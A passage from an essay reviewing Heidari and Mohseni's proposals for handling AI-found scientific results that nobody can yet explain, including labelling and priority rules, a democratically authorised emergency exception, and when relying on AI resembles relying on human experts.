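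They concede that money spent on explaining treatments that already work cannot go towards finding new ones, but they do not estimate how large this cost would be. They also want new researchers to do the skilled parts of research without AI until they are competent, and all researchers to understand a method before adopting it. Both habits would slow discovery if AI were better at these tasks.

Another objection is that AI systems could count as members of the scientific community. If one system can explain a theorem and another can criticise the explanation, perhaps the community does understand the theorem. Heidari and Mohseni reply that science serves human ends, so its aim is human understanding. On its own, this reply comes close to settling the question by definition.

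Their practical argument is stronger. An AI system's understanding does not help people contest anything unless they come to share it. At present, AI systems also stake no reputation on their claims, and a profession cannot discipline them as it can its members. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this could change. If AI systems could truly answer for their claims, people would have to decide whether to share control of research with them.

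### Rules for results that nobody can explain

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings from understood ones so that scientists can use a result they don't yet understand without forgetting that they don't understand it. The table shows how their four proposed rules apply to an imaginary heart drug found by AI and to the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

| Rule | Heart drug | Generalised Riemann hypothesis |
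|---|---|---|
| Labelling: a paper states whether anyone can explain its AI-found result | It works in trials, but nobody knows how | Lean has accepted the proof, but specialists are only beginning to explain it |
| Dependence: an argument that uses an unexplained result says so | A team designing a similar drug says it is copying an effect it cannot explain | A paper that uses Miller's guaranteed test for primes says that the guarantee depends on an unexplained proof |
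| Building understanding: funders pay for explanations, and institutions give credit for them | A laboratory gets a grant to find the mechanism | Michael Rubinstein's draft on the proof's methods counts as research |
| Priority: explain first the results whose failure would do most harm, that many others depend on, or that affect what people should pursue | High, because millions of people may take it for decades | High, because many theorems depend on it |

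The rules are cheap to adopt, and reviewers can catch a false label by asking the authors to explain the result. But a yes-or-no label would not suit the four-colour theorem, since people could explain the plan but not follow every case. Labels might also become too common to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of results are unexplained and each paper relies on 20 earlier results chosen at random. The share of papers that would need a warning is

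1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Readers would probably start to ignore a general warning, so a useful one would have to name the unexplained result and state how much of the argument depends on it.

Doctors need no exception to these rules to prescribe the heart drug. Heidari and Mohseni allow an exception only for research so urgent that people hand even the interpretation of results to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected, or their legitimate representatives, must decide democratically to hand it over. The researchers must disclose that they did so, and the results must get priority for later study. People still decide which questions matter and what the results mean for them.

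In a pandemic, a parliament might let an AI system design and interpret vaccine studies for six months. The parliament would be wise to agree on the terms before a pandemic starts, since a proper debate during one could take up much of the time saved. Proving a theorem would probably never be urgent enough to justify this. A disease that kills the same number of people every year is a harder case, because it may never look like an emergency.

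### When an AI system is like an expert

Relying on an AI weather forecast is quite similar to relying on an expert. Anyone can compare the forecast with the weather, and meteorologists can test the model or consult a different one. If the model starts to fail, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts still has a physics-based model and people who know how to run it. The public does not understand how the AI forecast is made, but this was also true of older forecasts.

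Relying on AI is less like relying on experts when nobody can check the answers independently. Hardwig's layperson can judge a doctor by asking other doctors, but asking copies of the same model is more like asking the doctor again. According to Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, even in mathematics an answer is fragile if people cannot survey the steps behind it, and somebody very skilled has to check it. Lean automates much of that checking, but someone still has to judge what the statement being proved means.

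Hardwig also allows a layperson to reject an expert who is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. People have long experience of spotting such motives in one another, but much less experience with AI systems. An expert who misleads people can lose a job or licence. With an AI system, some person or firm has to bear that risk instead, and must have the power to stop using the system.

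Reliance on the same system can be reasonable in one place and not in another. Suppose two hospitals buy the same program for reading eye scans. One tests it every month on scans from its own patients, and its specialists can overrule it. The other has laid off its specialists and has only the seller's test results, which come from patients who may be quite different from its own.
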